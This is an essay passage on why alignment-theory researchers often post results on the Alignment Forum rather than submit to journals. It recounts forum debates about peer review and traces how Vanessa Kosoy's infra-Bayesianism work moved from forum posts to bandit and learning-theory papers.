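Translating a framework for referees is worth the trouble only if the author values their comments or their approval. Some authors thought they already had better readers on the Alignment Forum, where comments can arrive within days from people who opened the post because the subject interests them, and the author can correct a mistake as soon as someone finds it. If everyone who could use a theorem already reads the forum, publishing it in a journal would only show it to the same people months later.

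On this view, forum comments lower f, the value of referees' feedback in the rule for when to submit. In the invented example, cutting f from 5 days to zero raises the chance of acceptance needed to justify submitting from 62.5% to 75% for the grant-funded researcher, and from 12.5% to 15% for the doctoral student. At a 25% chance, the student still submits and the researcher still doesn't. Good forum comments would change the researcher's decision only if referees' feedback would otherwise be worth more than 20 days of work. A report that found a fatal gap in a proof might be worth that much, but most reports probably aren't.

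### The founders' case and Tomasik's

When the forum launched in 2018, its developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal, but that they now thought a website could do peer review faster and more comprehensively. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) repeats the argument and lists the advantages: immediate publication, shareable links, and quality ratings from many readers, which it calls a form of peer review. By then the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about four and a half comments per post. A conference paper gets roughly as many reviewer reports, though a forum comment may be only a single line.

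The developers had also surveyed the people they invited to the beta version, and 34 replied. Of eight kinds of content, these users most wanted new theoretical research of the sort MIRI did. They gave it 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant wanting such a post every week or two. Agency theorists therefore had unusually good grounds for thinking their readers were already on the site. The survey could not measure how many interested experts had never heard of it. Habryka named reaching new people as a core goal, but he meant people who wanted to start doing alignment research, not established academics in neighbouring fields.

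Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering rather than agency, made a more general case for publishing online in *Why I Usually Don't Formally Publish My Writings*. Tomasik treats a personal website as a public research notebook, where updating an old article takes a few minutes and readers' corrections go straight into the text. "Publishing online is my form of peer review," Tomasik wrote. Journals also discourage things that Tomasik thinks help readers, such as long quotations and screenshots of other people's tables.

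Authors can correct their forum posts but do not always do so. The infra-Bayesianism sequence still has obsolete notation because updating every proof would have been a large job. Tomasik also admitted that most articles on the site were not original or thorough enough for a journal, so the argument for leaving work there is weaker when the work is a finished theorem.

Many academics share these complaints about journals. Vuorre (2025), in *Against publishing*, cited an average turnaround of 111 days and pointed to an open reviewing platform that costs €369 per article. A forum user who had moved from neuroscience objected that journals keep experts' discussion of a paper private, and recalled a proposal from about 2003 for neuroscience to publish much as the forum does. Neuroscientists kept their journals, which this user attributed to habit. But they also need papers for jobs and grants,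 which is why many people who think poorly of peer review still submit to it.

Tomasik's earlier list of pros and cons, *Is It Better to Blog or Formally Publish*, is more favorable to journals. While preparing an academic paper on the ethics of reinforcement learning, Tomasik had to look for previous work and found dozens of fascinating articles that he would not have read otherwise. He did this search before any referee was involved, and a forum author could do the same, but commenters rarely insist on it. In 2015 Tomasik added that papers were mostly not worth the effort for anyone who didn't want tenure, except perhaps for those who could get funding as graduate students.

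### Krueger, Byrnes and Manheim

When Krueger urged researchers to write papers, they first replied that they could just talk to each other, since everyone they wanted to reach was already working with them. Krueger asked about the people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, at a time when more machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. In Krueger's brief, stylised retelling, they granted the point and then cited their lack of time and skill. Krueger published this account in 2023, and a long argument followed in the comments.

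Before the forum existed, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, defended its papers against a critic who thought conversations and mailing lists were better. Muehlhauser agreed that nearly all the research happened in conversation, but said the papers were for busy people who use peer review to decide what to read, and that they also forced their authors to write clearly. He gave two examples of people whom papers had drawn in, both readers of "Astronomical Waste", by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One was Nick Beckstead, whom the Alignment Forum's developers later thanked for helping to make the site possible. However, Muehlhauser also said that far more people read the institute's papers on its website than in journals, so a preprint might have reached the same readers just as well.

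Byrnes, the brain-like AI researcher whose series arXiv rejected, was the critic mentioned earlier who feared that conference papers would take time from research. Byrnes added that alignment researchers with university posts were already explaining the field to their colleagues, and that good ideas would spread through them. Anyone who could write a paper without the forum's jargon could also write a blog post without it, in far less time. Byrnes compared alignment to climate modelling, where most modellers should spend most of their time improving their models, in their own technical language, and leave popular books to those who like writing them.

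Byrnes also disputed the claim that academics don't read posts. After two years of full-time work without a peer-reviewed paper about it, Byrnes was fairly confident that many more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if Byrnes had put the same effort into journal articles. When Byrnes had read some neuroscientists' papers closely and talked to them about their work, they sometimes remarked that Byrnes might be the first person to read the paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees.

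Manheim thought Byrnes was unusually proactive, and that most people would find publishing easier than getting noticed in this way. Someone early in their career who lacks Byrnes's doctorate may struggle to be taken seriously without a publication record. This seems right, since Byrnes's success owed a lot to approaching people directly, and a theorist who posts a framework and waits should expect less. Another academic in the discussion had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author. Others found the argument too loosely tied to mathematics or code to judge whether it was wrong.

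Manheim's main objection, as mentioned earlier, was that papers are public goods, so authors who consider only themselves will publish too little. But Byrnes was also considering other people, who would have benefited from the research that papers displace. Forum posts are also public goods. Tomasik (2012), in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, had used the same idea to argue for discussing things openly online instead of in private correspondence.

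The relevant benefit is therefore what a paper adds for readers once the post is public. In the earlier example, that benefit was 80 days, and submission is worthwhile for the field as long as the benefit exceeds 60 days. If most of the likely users read the forum, the benefit could easily fall below 60 days, and Byrnes would be right. Manheim would probably be right about a result that economists or statisticians could use.

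Manheim also worried that, without referees, authors can easily believe they are making progress on work that a referee would quickly reject as incomplete or as a repetition of something they had never read. This is a real danger in agency theory, where others had discovered an infra-Bayesian update rule earlier. Manheim proposed that authors post a preprint, send it to a journal for the referee reports, and then decide whether to finish the process, so that they get the feedback without committing to months of revisions.

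### Two posts reviewed like papers

In 2021, the alignment researchers Shimi, Collman and Perret tried to find out what peer review on the forum would look like. *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* described their plan to review a range of posts in depth and learn from authors' and readers' reactions. Shimi reported usually commenting on posts close to Shimi's own research, or noting down ideas that came up while reading.

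When asked for suggestions, several people offered their own posts. One had never received any feedback on a post about communication and preferences, so comments do not always arrive in days, or at all. Another wanted readers to try hard to find flaws in a few posts that seemed solid. This author said "true but not useful" would be a valid objection, because the posts were meant to be useful as well as correct.

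The first review was Shimi's *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, which assessed a post by Daniel Kokotajlo (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten). Kokotajlo described five things developers might do with a trillion times the computing power they had in 2020, such as simulating evolution, and argued that this much would very likely be enough for transformative AI. An existing forecast by Ajeya Cotra put the chance at only 50%. Kokotajlo argued that someone who raised it to 80% should also expect such AI sooner.

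The reviewers found the five scenarios worrying but too thinly described, with important steps left to the references. Their main criticism was that the post never defended its central premise, that so much computing power would be available soon. Kokotajlo replied under LessWrong's copy of the review that the post had no such premise and used a trillionfold increase as an upper limit on what would be needed. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that 12 factors of ten or fewer would be enough, including a 20% chance that six or fewer would. If they raise the 50% to 80% and scale the chances for smaller increases in proportion, the 20% becomes 32%, and six factors of ten might come fairly soon.

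Shimi admitted misreading a sentence, but still doubted that scenarios needing 12 factors were evidence about six. Another participant shared the doubt and explained it with two coin tosses. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if only the second is heads, and 3 if neither is. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scaling up the other two chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%. But the right answer is 50% each, because you have learned nothing about the first coin. Kokotajlo pointed out that heads on the second coin also rules out half of the ways to score 1. The disagreement then narrowed to whether the scenarios similarly rule out some of the cases in which a little computing power would be enough.

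Authors rarely get to argue with a journal's referees at such length, and when they do, readers almost never see the exchange. But the review's most important objection rested on a misreading that three careful people had failed to catch. The organiser of a later round of prizes for reviews agreed that the objection was unfair to the post, but still valued the detailed comments on the scenarios.

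Perret wrote the second review, of "Learning Normativity" by Abram Demski of MIRI. This post is much closer to agency theory. Demski wanted machines to learn norms roughly as people learn a language, without any source of feedback they can fully trust. They would need feedback on how to interpret feedback, then feedback on that, and so on without end. The post sets out what a solution would have to do and tests one candidate, which falls short.

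The reviewers thought language was a poor example because it has no single standard of correct use; journalists and novelists follow different norms about facts. They also wanted definitions of "feedback" and "process", a stronger case that the problem mattered for safety, and a separate post for the technical section at the end. A good referee might have made similar comments, but the reviewers discussed where the technical argument belonged and hardly touched on whether it was correct. Neither review involved checking a theorem's proof, which is one of the main things an agency theorist would want from a journal.

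No third review is known. Two reviews come to about one for every thousand posts then on the forum.

### What commenters look at

LessWrong has a larger scheme, an annual review in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote. Nominations are much easier to get than reviews. Halfway through the second round, according to *Review Voting Thread*, users had nominated 121 posts but written only 51 reviews, compared with 118 reviews the year before. These figures cover every subject on the site.

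In the winter of 2022–23, Habryka asked alignment researchers in *Review AI Alignment posts* to use the scheme for their own field. Many of them had said they wanted more of a review process, which suggests that comments did not already provide one. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. Habryka also admitted neglecting the forum's design for quite a while and thought the forum was not working that well.

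Habryka had mentioned Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, as someone who wanted more review, but Shah had mixed feelings. Many alignment posts seemed to Shah to be confused or to state conclusions without arguing for them, but Shah thought the likely reviewers would be no better than the authors. Shah expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, because forum commenters did not seem very good at engaging with details. Another participant had the same impression and thought academic referees engaged with details more. Someone objected that a reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the author, even if not fewer. Shah accepted this but still did not expect reviewers to catch much.

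Shah was thinking partly of machine learning papers, which many forum readers lack the background to judge. These readers may be better at judging theorems, since many of them know the mathematics of agency well. But an outside expert can still find things that insiders miss, as Open Philanthropy's reviewer did in the proof of MIRI's delayed-feedback theorem.

Authors also get a lot of feedback that doesn't appear in public comments. Colleagues sometimes review a draft in detail before the author posts it. Shah mostly sent his comments on papers privately, and estimated that making them suitable for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work. In one debate about limiting an AI system's side effects, he and Turner switched to private messages and, by Shah's estimate, reached a shared understanding about five times faster. A theorist with colleagues like these may have little need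 for referees, but a newcomer working alone gets only the public comments.

Because forum readers have similar interests, an agency theorist would find them well informed and sympathetic, but less likely to question shared assumptions. Shah once looked through about 20 recent posts and judged that nearly all came from one viewpoint, close to MIRI's, with a strong focus on utility functions and exact results. That discouraged Shah from taking part. A review of one infra-Bayesian post opened with a warning that the reviewer was hardly impartial.

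Another participant in Habryka's discussion doubted an argument they had heard, that researchers already got all the feedback they needed from their peers. Authors will seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use. Readers will also offer too little careful criticism, because it takes effort to write. This participant was considering a journal with paid reviewers, and a philanthropically funded Alignment Journal has since taken up the general idea. Others have considered reviewing posts where they were published. In April 2026, the team at The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, discussed whether it should still evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord on the limits of reinforcement learning (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

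Forum comments replaced some of what referees do, especially giving quick reactions and arguing about whether an idea matters. They were less reliable for checking proofs and pointing authors to earlier work. Many authors may still have been satisfied with them, because they would not have known about errors that a referee would have found but commenters missed.

### Rivals, dislike and secrecy

Krueger also suggested a cynical explanation, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a research area. Anyone who wants to work on it has to talk to the researchers already there, who can act as gatekeepers. Those researchers also need not worry that someone with more skill and experience will make their work obsolete.

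One commenter objected that anybody could follow a link and read the posts, whereas many journals charge for access. Another pointed out that the forum gives authors little protection, since an academic could take an idea from a post, publish it and get most of the credit. Krueger then explained that the claim was more about the effect of authors' choices than their intentions. With more competition, authors would have more reason to write for academics.

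This explains the motives of the best-known theorists poorly. Wentworth used his post on selection theorems to ask other people to prove more of them, and Kosoy advertised jobs and a prize. People guarding their territory would not normally do either. The effect Krueger described is more plausible, because someone who wants to work on a framework with unusual notation and no textbook may well have to ask its inventors for help, whether or not they like being asked.

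The commenter who had raised the risk of stolen ideas thought authors were sincere when they said papers were not worth the effort. They might be right, or they might exaggerate the effort because academic writing and publishing are boring and frustrating. The commenter found either explanation much more likely than the moat, but agreed with Krueger that more people should publish, because the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world later, and time was now running out.

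Tomasik openly admitted disliking the process, listing as "irrational" reasons a dislike of writing to other people's requirements, annoyance at being told to make changes, and impatience with waiting months for a reply. Dai's decision to give up on academic publishing after one rejection looks similar. Dislike also helps explain why authors might not submit a finished preprint. Most of the writing is done, but they still face referees, waiting and requests for changes. In the rule, dislike adds to c, which may be larger than the working hours suggest.

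Secrecy, as in MIRI's 2018 policy, is a better explanation for work that nobody posted. Tomasik also warns in his list of pros and cons that some discoveries in computer science could speed up technology before society has safeguards ready. Some authors with such worries might share a result with a small audience of alignment researchers but not want to advertise it to machine learning researchers in general, which could explain why a post never became a paper of any kind. This is a poor explanation for Cartesian frames, finite factored sets or natural latents, because their authors put them on arXiv, where machine learning researchers look for new work.

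## How infra-Bayesianism reached a journal

Infra-Bayesianism is the most informative case for comparing these explanations, because Vanessa Kosoy posted results from this research on the forum for years before beginning to publish them in a journal and at conferences. By the time the journal paper came out, Kosoy had finished a master's degree, begun a doctorate, turned to a more familiar kind of problem and found new funders, but some of these changes came too late to explain the paper.

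### When no hypothesis is true

A learning agent usually starts with a set of hypotheses about its surroundings and uses its observations to pick out the right one. Most guarantees about such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. This is a poor assumption in the real world because an exact description of the world would have to include the agent itself and any other equally complicated agents, which would make it too large for the agent to hold.

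The same difficulty arises in games. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. So if Alice's strategy is on the list, Bob may have to play one that isn't, which makes Alice's assumption false.

In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked about an agent that watches a sequence of bits and understands only the even-numbered ones. Kosoy answered that bad guesses about the odd bits can ruin what the agent learns about the even ones.

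In an invented example, an agent starts out thinking hypotheses A and B equally likely. Under A, even bits are 1 with probability 80% and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under B, even bits are fair coin tosses and odd bits are 1 with probability 90%. A is right about the even bits, but every odd bit is actually a 1. After 20 bits of each kind, with 16 ones among the even bits, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of B. The agent now treats the even bits as coin tosses, although it began with a hypothesis that described them correctly.

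An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis about the even bits alone. For example, the hypothesis that even bits are 1 with probability 80% is the set of all probability distributions in which this holds, whatever the odd bits are. A set of distributions is a credal set if it is closed and convex, where "convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Decision theorists and economists had worked with credal sets for decades.

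The agent then picks the action with the best worst-case expected reward:

best action = the a that maximises min over P in C(a) of E_P[reward]

where C(a) is the credal set for action a. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machine arms that pay $1 or nothing:

| Arm | Chance of paying $1 | Expected reward at the midpoint | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Exactly 50% | 50 cents | 50 cents |
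| Right | Between 40% and 90%, and may change every round | 65 cents | 40 cents |

An agent that averages over the range pulls the right arm, while an infra-Bayesian agent pulls the left arm and can count on 50 cents a round, however the right arm behaves.

The obvious objection is that this is too cautious, because the agent gives up 40 cents a round if the right arm would have paid 90% of the time. Appel and Kosoy's partial answer is that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the agent's list also includes "the right arm pays at least 80% of the time", and that is true, an agent that learns well under every hypothesis on the list will eventually earn about 80 cents a round or more.

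### The sequence of 2020

Alexander Appel and Kosoy spent five months on the posts that introduced the theory, and signed them Diffractor and Vanessa. Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and turned sketches into full proofs. Two technical posts followed the introduction within about a day, and more appeared in spring 2021.

The infra-Bayesianism posts were an attempt to rebuild a large part of probability theory. They develop new versions of expected values, updating, priors and Bayes' theorem, and apply them to decisions. This required a lot of new vocabulary. An "infradistribution" takes the place of a probability distribution, "Murphy" is whatever picks the worst case, and "Nirvana" is a state of very high or infinite reward.

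Credal sets alone were not enough, because an agent that updates them in the obvious way may abandon its own best plan. Appel and Kosoy showed this with an example. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in, but it has no probabilities for them.

| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
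|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Naming the side that the coin shows guarantees only 0.25.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, either answer could earn 0 or 1, so it no longer has a reason to stick to "tails". Appel and Kosoy solve this by recording what the agent would have earned, on average, from the branch that did not happen. Since the agent planned to say "tails" there, this is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse heads. When this is added back in, "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and "heads" 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan. The theory's basic object is therefore a distribution, scaled by the probability of what the agent has seen, together with an extra number for the reward from the other branches.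 Appel and Kosoy called this pair an "a-measure".

Few people could follow all this. Appel and Kosoy warned that the posts were like a mathematics textbook, with new concepts building on one another, and that nobody could read them in one sitting. They offered a group reading on a chat server where they would answer questions. Two years later, Filan told Kosoy that many people seemed to be putting off reading the posts because they looked "a bit mathy". Kosoy had just advertised a job for someone to help communicate the theory. Other people wrote several introductions, and in March 2023 a forum user announced a $500 prize for explaining the theory in the language of game theory.

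Forum comments could have replaced referees only to a limited extent for infra-Bayesianism. Even well-disposed readers mostly could not read the posts within days, so they could not comment that quickly.

### A rule from 1993

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published the update rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 1993), 27 years before the forum sequence. They were looking for ways to revise beliefs that cannot be reduced to a single probability distribution, because many economic models needed such methods.

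In the interview with Filan, Kosoy volunteered that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule. The episode's notes, which Chartable reproduces, link to the 1993 paper for the rule. Kosoy said the economists had described it as a way of ranking plans and did not have the a-measures. Kosoy still claimed some contribution to the rule, as well as credit for combining it with reinforcement learning and applying it to problems where something predicts the agent's choice.

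A referee from economics might well have pointed this out in 2020, and a thorough search for related work might have found it earlier. But the oversight did little damage, because the rest of the theory does not depend on who discovered the rule, and the paper that eventually reached a journal does not use it.

### From a general theory to bandits

At the end of the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan encouraged listeners to read the posts and added, "Maybe it'll be a paper someday." The paper that came out in 2025 contained a new result, not a rewritten version of the posts. The result was on "unrealizable bandits", a topic that *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* had listed among those still to be written about.

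| | Forum sequence, 2020 | Journal paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A general theory of belief, updating and decision | Repeated choice between arms |
| Beliefs | Sets of a-measures | Credal sets |
| Predictors of the agent's choice | Included | Left out |
| Main achievement | Updating that keeps the agent to its plans | A learning algorithm with regret growing as √N |
| Vocabulary | Infradistributions, Murphy, Nirvana | Imprecise probability, zero-sum games |

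Bandit problems, named after slot machines, are among the simplest models of learning by acting. Theorists had mostly studied two kinds: stochastic bandits, in which each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, and adversarial bandits, in which rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. Useful guarantees for adversarial bandits require either a limited number of arms or rewards that depend on the arm in some regular way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* covers cases in between. Each arm has a fixed credal set, and in every round an adversary picks any distribution from that set. The agent does not know which credal set belongs to which arm. Kosoy pointed out that this is a zero-sum game between the agent and the adversary, so the paper did much of the work the forum prize had been offered for.

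In one of its examples, the residents of a district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and both roads cross a third road at traffic lights. The expected number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. In Kosoy's model, the average wait at a light that is red for r seconds in every c-second cycle is r²/(2c) seconds. If both lights are red for 30 seconds in every 60, residents wait an average of 7.5 seconds wherever they go. If the beach road's light is red for 20 seconds and the cinema road's for 40, the average waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds. The equal setting is much better on a day when everyone goes to the cinema, and a planner who cannot predict the split has to allow for such days.

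Kosoy thanked Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the supervisor of the master's thesis behind the paper, for stressing the need for examples.

### What the journal paper proved

The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis, judging it by its worst case, and optimistic across hypotheses, acting on the one with the best guarantee. In the example of the two slot machine arms, suppose the agent's only other hypothesis is that the right arm always pays at least 60% of the time. That hypothesis offers the best guarantee, so the agent starts by pulling the right arm. As long as the arm pays 60 cents or more on average, the agent loses nothing by its own standard, even if the hypothesis is false. If the average settles at 45 cents, the agent eventually rules the hypothesis out and switches to the left arm. The agent only has to learn whether acting on a false hypothesis is costing it money, not everything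 about the right arm.

The theorem does not cover this example because it requires credal sets that come from equations, such as the constant total number of trips in the traffic example, rather than from inequalities like "at least 60%". Kosoy had tried simple inequalities on the expected reward and found that they often led to poor guarantees.

Regret is the shortfall from what the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis. If V is the best guaranteed reward per round, then after N rounds

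regret = N·V − expected total reward

The main theorem gives an upper limit on regret that holds for every hypothesis in the class and everything the adversary might do:

regret = Õ( R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C )

The symbol Õ hides constant factors and logarithms. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the expected outcome, and C is the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. R measures how unevenly the problem is scaled. S is at most 1, and it is small when the outcomes that a hypothesis allows lie only at or near the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of arms does not appear in the formula, so it can be infinite.

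The √N factor matters most. If the other factors in the formula multiplied to 1, total regret would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so average regret per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Learning theorists know this rate from ordinary bandit problems and can immediately see that it is good.

But everything else can multiply to much more than 1. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month to control three symptoms, one of which is unpredictable. The paper gives D_Z = 10, D_W = 5, S = 1 and R of at most 12, which makes the main term about 4,600·√N. If the best and worst months differ by one unit of reward, no doctor could lose more than N units in N months. So even without the hidden factors, the guarantee would become informative only after about 21 million months. The algorithm might do far better than its guarantee, but the theorem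 shows what agents can learn in principle and is not yet of practical use.

Kosoy acknowledged other weaknesses. For ordinary linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of the arm, the theorem gives regret proportional to D²√N in D dimensions, but other researchers had reached D√N in 2008. The paper also does not consider how long the algorithm takes to run.

Kosoy completed the *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in May 2024. It is more than 160 pages long and opens with a long introduction to ordinary bandit theory. It also proves lower bounds, which show among other things that no similar guarantee is possible without R or S. The 75-page journal version of July 2025 leaves these out and refers readers to the thesis.

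### Three more papers

Appel and Kosoy presented more general results at COLT that summer, under the name "robust" decision making. They removed one factor of D_Z from the guarantee for linear bandits, a tenfold improvement for a problem with ten dimensions. They also extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, and reduced the growth of regret in that setting from T^(2/3) to √T over T episodes.

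Their method for predicting outcomes works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and an extra, pessimistic bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept differing from a true hypothesis's predictions, its bettor would reliably make money and end up with more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible. The pessimist's bets similarly keep the market from persistently overestimating rewards. Appel and Kosoy credited the idea partly to the conference version of logical induction, an earlier piece of agency theory that had passed peer review.

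In the paper for COLT 2026, Kosoy dropped probabilities altogether. The learner predicts a set of possible labels, such as the emojis that might come next in a chat. If h*(x) is the set of labels that are truly possible in situation x, a prediction α counts as correct when the observed label y satisfies

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The prediction has to include what happened but nothing that the true rule forbids. A learner that lists every emoji would always include the right one, but would make a mistake whenever the rule forbids some emoji.

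Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in N rounds can only stay bounded, grow like √N or grow like N, depending on the class of rules. The task can be much harder than ordinary prediction. With 1,024 candidate rules that each allow a single label, one of them true, a learner never needs to make more than 10 mistakes. Kosoy gave a class of 1,024 set-valued rules that can force 1,023 mistakes. The paper also connects the new problem to "apple tasting", in which the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it decides to taste it. The same three rates were already known for apple tasting, and Kosoy showed why they match.

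Kosoy and Pathak returned to bandits in October 2026 and took up the question of running time that the journal paper had left open. They considered the case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of equations

C·y + B·x + d = 0

linking the arm x to the expected outcome y. The equations must also cut the ball of outcomes at a clear angle, which is the earlier condition on S. Their main theorem is that some algorithm, for every number of rounds T and every true hypothesis h*, runs in time polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, with regret

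R_T ≤ Õ(√T)

No algorithm can guarantee regret lower than √T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. The simpler version of the algorithm plays one arm for a fixed block of rounds before reconsidering, and its regret is about T^(2/3), or 10,000 after a million rounds. The final version ends a block as soon as the average outcome differs too much from what past data support, which lowers the regret to about 1,000. GPT 6 Astra contributed this improved bound. Both figures omit factors hidden in the bounds.

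Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes are probability distributions over a finite list of results, which form a simplex instead of a ball, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. No efficient algorithm then exists unless P = NP. The fast algorithm therefore applies to a much narrower class of problems than the journal paper's guarantee does.

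### What stayed on the forum

None of these papers contains the a-measures or the part of the theory that first interested many forum readers, which concerns agents whose choices can be predicted. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an infra-Bayesian agent treats the prediction as unknown and assumes that a wrong prediction would lead to infinite reward, called "Nirvana" in the forum posts.

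| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent acts as if the predictor were right and takes one box. Appel later recalled thinking of this as a "weird hack", but it turned out to follow from allowing empty credal sets, which represent events that a hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an impossible event has infinite value.

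The method fails in a version where the box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if the agent, on seeing a full box, would leave the $1,000 behind. A pessimistic agent has to consider that the predictor might leave the box empty because it wrongly expects the agent to take both. The prediction would then go untested, because the agent would never see a full box. Kosoy proposed either giving such events an infinitesimal probability or having the agent sometimes act at random, and she called both remedies a little hacky.

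Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy posted in November 2021, also has no known reviewed version. It describes how an agent can think of itself as part of the physical world. In the usual theory, the agent's hypotheses are about its own observations, so even a simple law of physics needs a complicated extra rule that translates particles into, say, camera pixels. Kosoy told Filan that this leads to absurd beliefs. If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, the AI takes seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, because in terms of pixels that idea is only slightly more complicated than the idea that the laws stay the same. A physicist would dismiss it, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

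In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the universe from the outside. The agent looks for places in it where its own source code is running, and expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. Kosoy hoped this would also stop an AI from wrongly concluding that it lives in a simulation because a simulation would need simpler translation rules. There was also preliminary work on using the theory to interpret quantum mechanics.

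Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built directly on the forum material in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which presents what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent stores a finite list of a-measures and updates them with the rule from 2020. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an uncertain environment, and that it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far it handles only simple problems where the agent's situation stays the same from round to round. A workshop at a reinforcement learning conference accepted the paper.

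Aryal and colleagues cite the forum posts for the mathematics, so they did not have to wait for a journal version. Most of the 15 authors are based at universities, from Purdue to Buenos Aires, but did the research as mentees in SPAR, a programme that introduces people to AI safety research. Their paper is therefore poor evidence that academics find forum posts on their own.

### Why the papers came when they did

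Kosoy does not seem to have explained publicly why the papers began in 2024. The simplest explanation is that the results did not exist earlier. In 2020, bandits were one item on a list of future topics, and the posts contained no theorem like the one in the journal. At least some of the time before the first preprint was spent on research, so not all of it was a delay in publishing.

The new funders came too late to explain the journal paper. Its acknowledgements list MIRI, Effective Ventures (then the parent charity of the Long-Term Future Fund), and a Hebrew University scholarship. Kosoy already had support of the first two kinds in the forum years. ARIA, the British government's research agency, first appears in the acknowledgements of the 2025 conference paper, alongside the older funders. Only the October 2026 preprint omits all the older funders and lists ARIA and Coefficient Giving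 instead. Public money may have encouraged the later papers, but Kosoy had begun to publish without it.

Kosoy's degrees explain the timing better. Kosoy had to write the master's thesis anyway, and it had to be readable by examiners who knew nothing of the forum. Most of the work of rewriting the forum material for academics was therefore done by the time the question of submitting to a journal came up. By then or soon afterwards, Kosoy had also joined Shay Moran's group at the Technion for the doctorate, where a reviewed paper would help too. Since the doctorate was on the same research, Kosoy could write for academics without setting the alignment work aside.

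University supervisors may also have influenced the content. Shalev-Shwartz asked for examples, which made the journal paper easier to follow for readers who weren't already concerned about superintelligence. The COLT 2026 paper uses a theory of partly defined hypotheses that Moran had helped develop. Independent theorists can find such tools in the literature but are less likely to have a colleague who developed them.

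It is less clear whether Kosoy chose bandits in order to be published. They made the work easier to review, since referees could compare the new guarantee with earlier ones line by line. But Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she usually started with the simplest model in which she could prove anything non-trivial, then removed the simplifying assumptions step by step. Bandits are an obvious place to start for anyone working this way. The journal may have received a conventional problem because the research had reached that stage, without any change in Kosoy's aims.

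Not every author needed a university post. Appel listed CORAL as his only affiliation on the COLT 2025 paper, so this report counts him as an independent researcher. However, his co-author was a doctoral student, and he could build on a published journal paper about a special case.

Kosoy also wrote the posts on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and the same degrees and funders could have helped that work. Yet five years after the posts, it has no known reviewed version, while four papers on the learning theory have appeared since 2024. Kosoy may not have had time for it. But the bandit papers addressed a problem referees already knew and used a known measure of success. For a paper on physicalism, Kosoy would first have to persuade referees that an AI's beliefs about a towel on its camera are a problem worth solving.

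## Venues created for alignment theory

Alignment researchers now run two venues where Kosoy would have less trouble persuading referees that the towel on the camera is worth a paper. The Proceedings of ILIAD grew out of a 2024 conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, and the Alignment Journal followed in 2026. The physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote the database of safety papers described earlier, has helped run both.

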